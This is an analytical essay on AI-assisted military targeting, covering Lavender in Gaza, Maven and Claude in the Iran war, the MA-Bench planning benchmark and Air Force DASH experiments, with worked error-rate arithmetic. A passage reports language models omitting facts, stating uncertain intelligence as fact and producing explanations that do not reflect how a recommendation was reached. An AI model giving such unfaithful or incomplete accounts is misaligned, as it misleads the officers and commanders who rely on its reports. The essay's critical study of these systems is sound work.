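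The best evidence about those features comes from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. In late 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with Lavender, that these features, and being named in Hamas files, could raise a person's score.

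Human Rights Watch drew on a 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of AI to conclude that Lavender probably used positive-unlabeled learning, in which engineers train a program on a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The Lieber Institute at West Point instead describes Lavender as supervised learning from labelled data. If Human Rights Watch is right, the system had no set of confirmed civilians to learn from, and its specificity would be hard to measure. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a similar gap in the Gospel after the 2021 Gaza war, because the military had discarded intelligence on possible targets that analysts had examined and rejected.

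Under strong assumptions, a program can correct for the missing labels. If the known militants are a random selection that makes up a share c of all militants, then

P(militant | features) = P(known militant | features) / c.

If half of all militants are known (c = 0.5), someone whose features give a 20% chance of being a known militant has a 40% chance of being a militant. But nobody outside a secret organisation can be sure of c, and the calculation assumes that the known members are a random selection, which is unlikely. One of +972's sources, a senior officer called B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Lavender may therefore have learned mainly from people unlike the junior members it was supposed to find.

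According to +972's sources, the military at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then approved sweeping use of Lavender, and officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had selected someone.

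B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male, because the armed wings have no women. This check can catch a woman selected by mistake but not a civilian man. Even if half of the wrongly nominated people in the first column of the table were women, removing all the women would raise precision only from 15.5% to 27%.

B. also said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from above to produce more. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. The researchers Rainer Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock give a similar account of the threshold in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview, but they rely heavily on Abraham's reporting, so their account is not independent confirmation.

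Some officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a person's judgement of who is a militant, and a program applies the same weights to everyone. But the program's results still depended on human judgement, because people had chosen the training examples and kept moving the threshold.

#### The military's denial and later reporting

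The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It called Lavender a database and said that analysts verify each target. It also told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF published a longer explanation in June 2024 (IDF, 2024). *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises that explanation as saying that a person's inclusion in Lavender was not enough to make him a lawful target.

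The claim that Lavender makes no predictions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that rates people by their similarity to known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes that this machine was either Lavender or another tool using the same technology. The claim about verification is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, because directives can require a check that some units skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

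More than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems gave the Washington Post a more varied account of the review. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and at the start of the war the military reduced this to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male.

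Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this article when they call the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They are right that commanders set the rules, but the article only partly supports their correction. It shows that many reviews took much longer than 20 seconds, but it also supports +972's claim that some involved almost no scrutiny. Nobody has published how many targets received each kind of review.

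The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One officer who spoke to +972 said mass strikes on junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but the magazine dates approval for the sweeping use of Lavender to about the end of that period. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked.

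The change from two pieces of human intelligence to one could matter a great deal. The first system in the table is right in 15.5% of its nominations. Suppose a report from a human source is nine times as likely to exist for a combatant as for a civilian (an invented figure), and the reports are independent of the software and each other. One report then raises the probability that the nominee is a combatant to 62%, and a second raises it to 94%. The second report adds much less if the second informant repeats the first, or if both rely on the same rumour that put the man in the database.

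### What Lavender's 10% could mean

Reports of Lavender's error rate use 10% for different quantities. Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, called it a "10% false positive rate", which in statistics means the share of civilians whom the system wrongly nominates. But 10% of Gaza's civilians is more than 220,000 people, about six times the 37,000 whom the system marked at its peak. Even if Lavender had screened only 500,000 men, that rate would have produced more than 37,000 wrong nominations.

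The figure cannot be overall accuracy either. If Lavender had misclassified 10% of 2.3 million people, it would have made 230,000 errors. At most 37,000 of these could have been wrong nominations, so at least 193,000 would have to be militants it missed, which is absurd.

Only precision fits among these readings, because staff reportedly drew their sample from people the system had already selected, and 90% of those selections seemed right. A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* gives the same number; it is a hostile summary by Turkey's state broadcaster of a newer +972 investigation. On this reading, Lavender's specificity would have been about 99.8%, far better than that of either system in the table. The sample does not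 measure how many militants the system missed.

The estimate of 3,700 wrongly marked people is much less certain than it looks. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would create a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which puts the number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The staff who checked the sample may also have repeated Lavender's errors if they used the same intelligence. No independent auditor has confirmed their result.

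The moving threshold is a bigger problem. Suppose a list of 10,000 people is 90% right, and lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people, only half of whom are militants. The longer list is still 77% right on average. But if the air force has already struck the targets with the highest scores, as B.'s account suggests it sometimes had, the next strikes fall on the added group, where half the people are civilians. Neither the original 90% nor the 77% average measures the risk the officers are then taking.

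The accuracy figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. +972 reports that they checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the remaining 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff counted 50 such employees among 500 people as correct, the share of fighters would be 80% rather than 90%.

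Errors can also arise after the system has identified the right person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Forces that tracked the phone would then bomb the wrong man at home with his family. If 90% of the names are right and a hypothetical 90% of the phones are still with their owners, and the two kinds of error are independent, about 81% of strikes will be aimed at the intended militant. The reported sample apparently covered only the names.

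The treatment of junior militants looks especially odd under the loss-based formula. One officer said verifying them wasn't worth the staff time, and another called them "garbage targets". If a junior militant matters little, L2 is small, and striking him should require a higher probability than striking a commander, but the military reportedly required less evidence. Scarce staff time is a good reason to check fewer people, but under the formula the unchecked people should stay off the strike list. The military's willingness to accept civilian deaths around such targets, discussed in a later section, further weakens the case for striking them.

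### From the test to the battlefield

A system can perform well in testing but badly in use because the cases have changed, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. The best-known example in military image recognition is Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and that its rate could fall below 30% in snow. The software has since changed, and no comparable public figure seems to exist for the version that US forces used against Iran in 2026.

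Even when it was new, the 60% figure described only one kind of error. It is closest to a measure of sensitivity, the share of tanks that the software recognised. It does not show how often the software labelled a bus as a tank, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of Maven's nominations were right.

Records of civilian deaths cannot easily fill this gap. Airwars reports that the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian death in strikes for which US forces had used computer vision to look for threats. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing metres from a car that was hit. The software could have classified the car correctly, so his death may not have resulted from a classification error.

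Counts of detections are even harder to interpret. Woodcock cites the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems as stating that real-time detection had found 850,000 targets in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025. She suggests that this could amount to half or more of the population and infrastructure. Her estimate assumes that each detection was of a different person or object, but a drone may detect the same car many times.

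Distribution shift can be worse with personal data, because war changes how everyone behaves. Suppose that in peacetime 60% of combatants and 5% of civilians change phones often. Among the 100,000 people in the earlier example, a system that flags frequent phone changes would flag 1,200 combatants and 4,900 civilians, so about 20% of the people flagged would be combatants. If bombing and evacuation then raise the shares to 80% and 60%, the system would flag 1,600 combatants and 58,800 civilians, and less than 3% of the people flagged would be combatants. These figures are invented, but one of +972's sources said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. A sample taken two weeks into the fighting could not show how well the system would work after months of displacement.

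An opponent can also cause such a shift on purpose. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, according to the Washington Post, and Israeli software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. Camouflage can sometimes be a clue, and Israeli engineers trained an image program to find a fabric that militants used to hide digging for buried rockets. But militants who learn of this can switch to another fabric or spread the old one over empty ground. The militants who hide most successfully drop off the list, so civilians make up a higher proportion of the people still on it.

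Uncertain labels are harder to detect because they can corrupt both the training and the test. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data labelled civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry as "Hamas operative". A program trained on their communications will tend to select other people who communicate like civil defence workers. If staff then test it against the same broad label, they will count those selections as correct.

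Published descriptions of Lavender differ on what it predicts. +972 describes a rating of whether someone is active in a military wing, Human Rights Watch refers to suspected affiliation with an armed group, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) says the system ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat. A retired member may be affiliated but inactive, and an armed man who belongs to no group may be a threat. Membership in a loosely defined organisation also depends partly on how analysts define it, whereas disagreement among analysts doesn't change whether a vehicle is a tank.

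All of these problems affect calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 people it rates as 90% likely to be combatants are combatants. A system can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every combatant scores 90 and every civilian scores 80, a threshold of 85 separates them without error, but a commander who reads 80 as an 80% probability will think every civilian is probably a combatant. A rating from 1 to 100 looks like a percentage, but staff can't read it as a probability until they have checked how many of the people given each rating are combatants.

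To compare the scores with actual outcomes, staff group recent cases by score, establish who was a combatant and calculate the share of combatants in each group. They need to include people below the threshold, or they will not find the militants the system missed. They also need to repeat the work as conditions change. Engineers can then adjust the scores to match the observed shares, although this will not help the system distinguish between people with identical features.

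A targeting system's accuracy is hard to establish in a war. TRT Haber, relaying +972, reports that the Israeli military listed as terrorists all the people killed after Lavender had marked them. If this is true, the records would count each mistaken strike as a success, and Lavender could appear to become more accurate as strikes killed more civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the systems.

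Israeli commanders had limited information too. Analysts could open a prediction and see the data behind it, but former officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An internal audit had found that some of the military's language software misunderstood Arabic slang, but a commander who knew this could not have told which findings to doubt.

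## Limited computation: planning software and language models

Even if every label on a target list were correct, a headquarters would still have to divide its aircraft and weapons among the targets. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have studied it since the 1950s. Each target has a value, each weapon has some probability of destroying each target, and the planner wants the assignment that destroys the most value on average.

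If each of m assets can go to any one of n targets, there are nᵐ possible assignments. Twenty assets and ten targets give 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all, and a twenty-first asset would raise that to 32,000 years.

A problem can have a huge number of options and still be easy to solve. Pairing 20 crews with 20 aircraft allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, but if each pair has a fixed score, a standard method finds the best arrangement in a fraction of a second. That method works because the score of one pair does not depend on the others. When weapons are assigned to targets, the scores do depend on each other, since a second weapon adds little if the first has probably destroyed the target already.

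### What the proof of NP-completeness implies

In 1986, Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related allocation problem, says more cautiously that they showed it to be "at least weakly" NP-complete. The term applies to the yes-or-no question of whether any assignment reaches a given total. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly with arithmetic, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems, including a version of Simon's travelling-salesman problem. Most computer scientists doubt that it exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

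The proof concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, and many real cases are easier. The 2014 paper shows that when the number of targets is fixed, a program can get as close to the best answer as the user likes without the computing time becoming unmanageable. According to its title, a paper listed in the bibliography of *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) solves large cases exactly "in seconds". So NP-completeness is no reason to assume that a particular plan is bad, though the plan may not be the best one.

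For large cases, programs usually use an approximation. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile defence programme, gives NP-completeness as its reason for using heuristics, which are rules that usually give decent answers but don't guarantee them. One simple heuristic is to fix the best available pair, then repeat with what remains. Suppose two drones have to photograph two buildings. Drone A has a 90% chance of getting a clear picture of the first building and an 80% chance for the second, while drone B has chances of 80% and 10%. The heuristic sends A to the first building and B to the second, for an average of 1.0 clear pictures, whereas swapping them gives 1.6.

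Many programs satisfice in Simon's sense, stopping when a plan is good enough or time runs out. They can have an advantage over his house seller because they can often calculate an upper limit on how good any plan could be. If the current plan reaches 95% of that limit, the user knows that further searching could gain at most the remaining 5%.

### The simplified objective behind a ranked list

The ceiling applies only to the formula in the program, which engineers often simplify to make it solvable. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assigning interceptors to incoming targets, explains that exact solutions can't be computed in real time at realistic scales, so practical systems use simpler scores for each interceptor-target pair. A program can therefore find the best answer to a simplified problem or an acceptable answer to a fuller one, and its ranked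 list doesn't show which it did.

According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), early versions of the problem held target values and weapon effectiveness constant. Researchers have since used different goals, such as destroying as many targets as possible, protecting friendly assets or reducing cost. The same targets can rank differently under each goal. None of these goals accounts for civilians near a target unless someone adds a term or a limit for them.

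A prototype from the US Military Academy shows how much such choices can matter. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes software in which a program practises a small infantry attack in a simulator until it finds a good plan. The program uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more points. Such training can take days or weeks, but Corbett allows six hours because small units often have no more time than that to plan. To keep the simulation manageable, he limits it to two squads of about ten soldiers with no vehicles or artillery. The soldiers move in fixed formations, and the simulator cannot represent a squad sending scouts ahead.

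The program gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad dies. It also gains 0.45 for each enemy death and loses 0.50 for each friendly death. The points table has no entry for civilians. Apart from small adjustments for movement, a plan that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own ten soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, while avoiding the fight scores about zero. Few commanders would prefer the first plan without asking what the attack was for.

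Corbett describes an early prototype, and later versions could use better rewards. But any reward must be numerical, and planners tend to choose things they can count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, compares the danger to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's use of the "body count" to measure progress in Vietnam.

### What language models add

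A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text is likely to come next. Unlike an assignment program, it can accept a question in ordinary language and work with reports that nobody has turned into numbers. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) concludes that summarising and drafting are the abilities armed forces can use most directly.

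Maven uses language models alongside older software. Computer vision marks objects in images, and a separate recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the language tools based on unpublished Palantir documents. One analyses documents that users upload, another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency claimed that computer vision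 made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again, though neither figure measures accuracy.

Staff could also use a language model to draft the written case for a strike. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon has used AI in Iran to rank targets and evaluate whether striking them would be legal. It does not attribute the legal evaluations to a particular model.

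#### What is known about Claude in Maven

Claude is a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified government networks, and CSIS wrote in spring 2026 that Claude had powered Maven's language functions until then. On-the-record statements are consistent with this account. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor.

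Officials have said much less about what Claude did in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes the declaration but does not link that figure to Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials told reporters Maven had helped to choose weapons as well as targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

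Press reports make more specific claims. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The News, reports that the military used Claude in the first day's strikes. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that unnamed sources told CNN that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

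Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says it is a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, because Maven is the more important system. That seems right about the software as a whole, since Maven had vision and ranking programs before it had Claude. But Claude's part is not minor, because if an analyst has a thousand reports and reads only a summary, the program that wrote the summary strongly influences which places she examines. No public record shows how often analysts relied on summaries in this way.

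Claude's place in Maven was also uncertain by then. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply models for classified networks, but when CSIS wrote, it was unclear whose models Maven would use.

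### How language models go wrong in planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of current models on military planning. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Twenty models each had to turn the documents into briefs of at most 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the experts wrote.

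The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Briefs from the main group of sixteen models contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. In Simon's terms, the missed inferences mainly reflect limited computation, because the necessary facts were in the packet.

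More computation did not reliably improve the models' scores. Raising their reasoning effort from low to high made them generate between ten and about a hundred times as much text while reasoning, but it changed scores by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and some scores fell.

The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a human staff would do better. Four trained planners who graded a sample of the briefs agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, a company that promotes AI agents for military planning, but they have published the documents, briefs and verdicts for others to check.

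#### Omitted and invented facts

About 60% of the missing points were plain omissions. In one scenario, a table listed seven governments and what each might offer. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph containing this table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reader who checked its citations would have found nothing false. Another brief from the same model and documents named all seven governments. In a targeting file, a summary that left out one analyst's doubt could do as much damage as the unconnected database did at Minab.

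Only 1.6% of the missing points involved incorrect or unsupported statements. This doesn't show that the models rarely invent facts, because the grader never saw the source documents and could not catch an invented detail that no requirement covered.

Models also presented uncertain reports as facts, such as an attribution given only moderate confidence in the intelligence summary. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. A brief that presents the reports as facts hides that uncertainty. In the brief's section on known facts, the grader found the listed mistakes in 44% of the places where a model could make them.

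That 44% is less certain than the figures on omissions. In a sample of 22 verdicts on the most serious kind of mistake, a majority of the planners found the mistake in 2 and the grading model found it in 10. The researchers attribute the poor agreement to the confusing format of such items, in which a "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake.

#### Limited context

A language model can use only its training and its context, the text it receives with a request. The longest set of documents in MA-Bench had about 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, and every model received the whole set. A headquarters that uses Maven has far more material, so a search program or a person has to choose what to give the model. If that choice leaves out the photograph of the playground, the model cannot use it.

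Answer length is also a limit. When the researchers removed the 3,000-word cap, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 and GPT-5.4's by 0.123, so the cap had caused some of the omissions. Commanders want short summaries because they have little time, so they will often face the same trade-off between brevity and completeness.

A safety filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, without any notice.

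#### Wording and stated reasons

A model calculates its answer from the whole request, so the wording can affect the result. Asking "What supports the view that this is a weapons store?" can lead a model to select different evidence than asking "What is this building used for?" MA-Bench gave every model the same instructions, so it cannot measure this effect. The two briefs on the seven governments show that answers can also differ when the wording is the same.

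A written reason also may not describe how the system produced a recommendation. Suppose an algorithm ranks a building third because an aircraft is nearby, and an officer asks a language model to explain the ranking. If the model receives only the intelligence file, it may write a convincing paragraph about the building's military importance, which had no effect on the rank. An explanation can also be inaccurate when the model makes the recommendation itself, because the explanation is generated text, not a record of the calculation. Staff can test a stated reason by removing the evidence it cites and running the request again. If the recommendation stays the same, that evidence was probably not decisive.

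MA-Bench graded only the finished brief, so it does not show whether stated reasons are faithful. Other evaluations provide much less evidence. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) reports favourable ratings of a tactical assistant's answers, but from only three Brazilian fighter pilots.

### The Air Force's tests of machine-generated plans

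The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of battle management with military crews present, and the crews then work on simulated problems. After the first round, in April 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. The table gives the main results published since then.

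| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) | MASH (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Draft courses of action | Three linked planning steps |
| Speed with AI | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute | 5 or 6 taskings in about an hour |
| Speed without AI | 3 plans in 16 minutes | About 19 minutes | 1 tasking in about an hour |
| Workable plans, AI | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool | Not published |
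| Workable plans, people | Not published | 48% | Not published |
| Who scored the plans | Not stated | The Air Force | Participating operators gave feedback |

#### DASH 2

Official and press accounts of DASH 2 differ in emphasis. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". It added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project and has no connection with the AI model of the same name, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

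Both accounts can be true if the human plans had faults too. If 70% of ten machine plans work, a commander has seven usable plans, compared with at most three from human planners, but someone still has to find the three bad ones. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like the infrared one take more expertise to catch than blatant ones.

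#### DASH 3

The 97% result comes from Henley's Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It compares the best of several tools, picked after the test, with typical human performance, which favours the machines. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, and the release doesn't give the number of plans or the scoring rules. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, even if the sample was small, so the design of the test matters more.

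Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described that design in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Both sides received about 20 pages of material beforehand. Organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company whose tool scored 97% had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use, so the score reflects considerable human preparation.

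Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. But the simulation did not fully include weather, which organisers added by hand as events such as airfield closures, so the result is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH 2. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

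The experiment is still evidence that software can beat hurried people on an unfamiliar problem once someone has prepared the data. War produces many such problems. Experienced planners using familiar systems might have done much better than 48%, and the software might have done worse with raw intelligence reports. MA-Bench is closer to a test with raw reports, but its 62% is a share of required items in a brief, which is not comparable with a share of workable plans.

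All these experiments also took the target as given. A plan to strike the school in Minab could have counted as viable and tactically valid if the crew's file listed the building as a naval base.

#### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies in MASH, a larger version of DASH. One tool proposed what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added supporting forces. Linking the tools may compound their errors. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time.

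In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and now completed five or six. The team had also had a week of practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Operators judged the software with its developers sitting behind them, an arrangement that helps improve a product but is a poor independent test. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing.

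The Air Force announced the results of another DASH round in September 2026. The round compared crews with and without the new tools and measured their work in real time (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*), but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

Even a thorough test may not stay valid for long. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks. A newer model may well be better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4 on MA-Bench. But a newer model may also fail in different places, so staff who have learned where the old one tends to leave things out would have to learn again.

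## Limited time: speed, volume and human review

Software can draft a strike plan in under a minute, but an officer may need twenty minutes to check whether the building in the plan is really a weapons store. She could always check longer, but at some point the disadvantages of further delay outweigh the benefits of more checking.

### When to stop checking

An officer reviewing an AI recommendation should keep checking as long as another minute is expected to prevent more harm than the delay causes. People tend to find the obvious mistakes first, so each further minute usually prevents less harm.

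Suppose a proposed target has a 10% chance of being wrong, and t minutes of checking reduce that chance to

p(t) = 0.10 × e^(−t/10).

After ten minutes the chance is about 3.7%, and after twenty it is about 1.4%. If a wrongful strike costs 1,000 units, then after t minutes of checking, one more minute avoids an expected loss of about

10 × e^(−t/10) units.

The officer should stop when this amount has fallen to the loss caused by a minute's delay. The table gives the result for three values of that loss. All these figures are invented.

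| Cost of a minute's delay | Stop checking after | Chance of error left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 23 minutes | 1% |
| 2 units | 16 minutes | 2% |
| 10 units | 0 minutes | 10% |

As long as some checking is worthwhile, the chance of error that remains afterwards doesn't depend on how many of the listed targets were wrong at the start. If 20% were wrong, an officer who loses 1 unit for each minute of delay should check for 30 minutes instead of 23, and would again stop when the chance of error reached 1%. So a headquarters that knows its records are old should spend longer on each one instead of accepting more errors. If the list had its original error rate but a wrongful strike would be twice as bad, perhaps because more people live nearby, she should also check for 30 minutes, and stop at 0.5%.

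The loss caused by delay varies widely between targets. Every minute matters when a missile launcher is about to fire, while a headquarters building that has stood for thirty years can usually wait until tomorrow. People can overestimate or underestimate this loss. If the officer thinks each minute of delay adds 10 units of loss when it really adds 1, she strikes at once, with an expected loss of 100 units. Checking for 23 minutes would have reduced the total to 33 units, with 23 from the delay and 10 from the remaining risk. But if each minute really adds 10 units and she checks for 23 minutes anyway, the total is 240 units, compared with 100 for striking at once.

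The formula also assumes that more checking time uncovers more errors. Suppose 2 of the original 10 percentage points come from mistakes that the officer's sources cannot reveal. She should then stop after 21 minutes with a 3% chance of error, and even a full day of checking would not bring it below 2%. At Minab, several reviews over the years left the wrong label in place. A new photograph can reduce the chance of error more than another hour with the old file.

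No headquarters knows its own error curve this precisely, so staff cannot calculate the best moment to stop checking, just as Simon's house seller could not calculate his best price. They can instead set a minimum standard, such as a recent photograph and two independent reports, and stop when a target meets it. Such a standard protects civilians only if commanders keep to it when they are in a hurry. At the start of the Gaza war, Israel reportedly halved the number of human sources it required for a Lavender nomination.

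### More strikes can mean more mistakes

The number of wrongful strikes is the error rate multiplied by the number of strikes. A force that carries out 100 strikes with an error rate of 10% makes 10 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but the force strikes three times as often, it makes 15 mistakes. According to CSIS, American forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have before the Maven Smart System. With ten times as many strikes, the number of mistakes stays the same only if the error rate falls by 90%.

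Fifteen mistakes are not necessarily a worse result than ten. The slower force hit 90 real targets and the faster one hit 285. If the war really required destroying all 285, the slower force would have needed about 317 strikes, about 32 of them wrongful, so the software spared civilians. But if commanders ordered the extra 200 strikes mainly because the software had supplied the targets, using it led to more deaths. Judging the software therefore requires knowing the military value of the additional targets, which can't be determined from the error rate or the number of strikes.

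Higher volume can also raise the error rate if the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose a team has 2,300 minutes for checking, and its errors follow the curve above. With 100 targets, each gets 23 minutes and the team lets through about one mistake. With 1,000 targets, each gets 2.3 minutes, the error rate is about 8%, and the team lets through about 80 mistakes, or eighty times as many for ten times the targets. When files are waiting, spending longer on one leaves less time to check the others, so the delay can do harm even if the target isn't going to move.

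### The military case for speed

Much military thinking about speed uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A commander sees a launcher move, works out what the movement means, chooses a response and carries it out. The result changes the situation, and she begins again. If she completes the loop faster than her opponent, the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that armed forces are drawn to AI partly because they expect it to make the loop faster and better.

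Critics have called Boyd's OODA loop too simple, too abstract and too focused on speed. Some accept it for air combat but see little use for it in managing a civil war or a nuclear crisis. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, replies that Boyd never meant it as a tested theory of how to win wars, and that the popular four-step version leaves out most of what he wrote. Boyd put the most weight on orientation, meaning the experience, traditions and beliefs through which people interpret what they see. He thought orientation also shapes what they notice.

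On this reading, going through the loop faster doesn't correct a mistaken belief unless people also receive and recognise evidence against it. An analyst who believes a compound is a naval base may interpret a new wall as extra security. An artillery crew whose shell misses a tank may see the miss and adjust within a minute, but a crew that destroys the wrong building sees a successful hit. Evidence that it was the wrong building may take weeks to arrive, if it arrives at all.

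Speed matters most against an opponent who can move or respond. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before the Iran war, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could react. That is a reason to hit many places in the first hours, including some fixed ones such as command posts, but not to hit every available military site that day. If striking a site would have made no difference to Iran's immediate response, staff could have left it for a later day and checked it properly.

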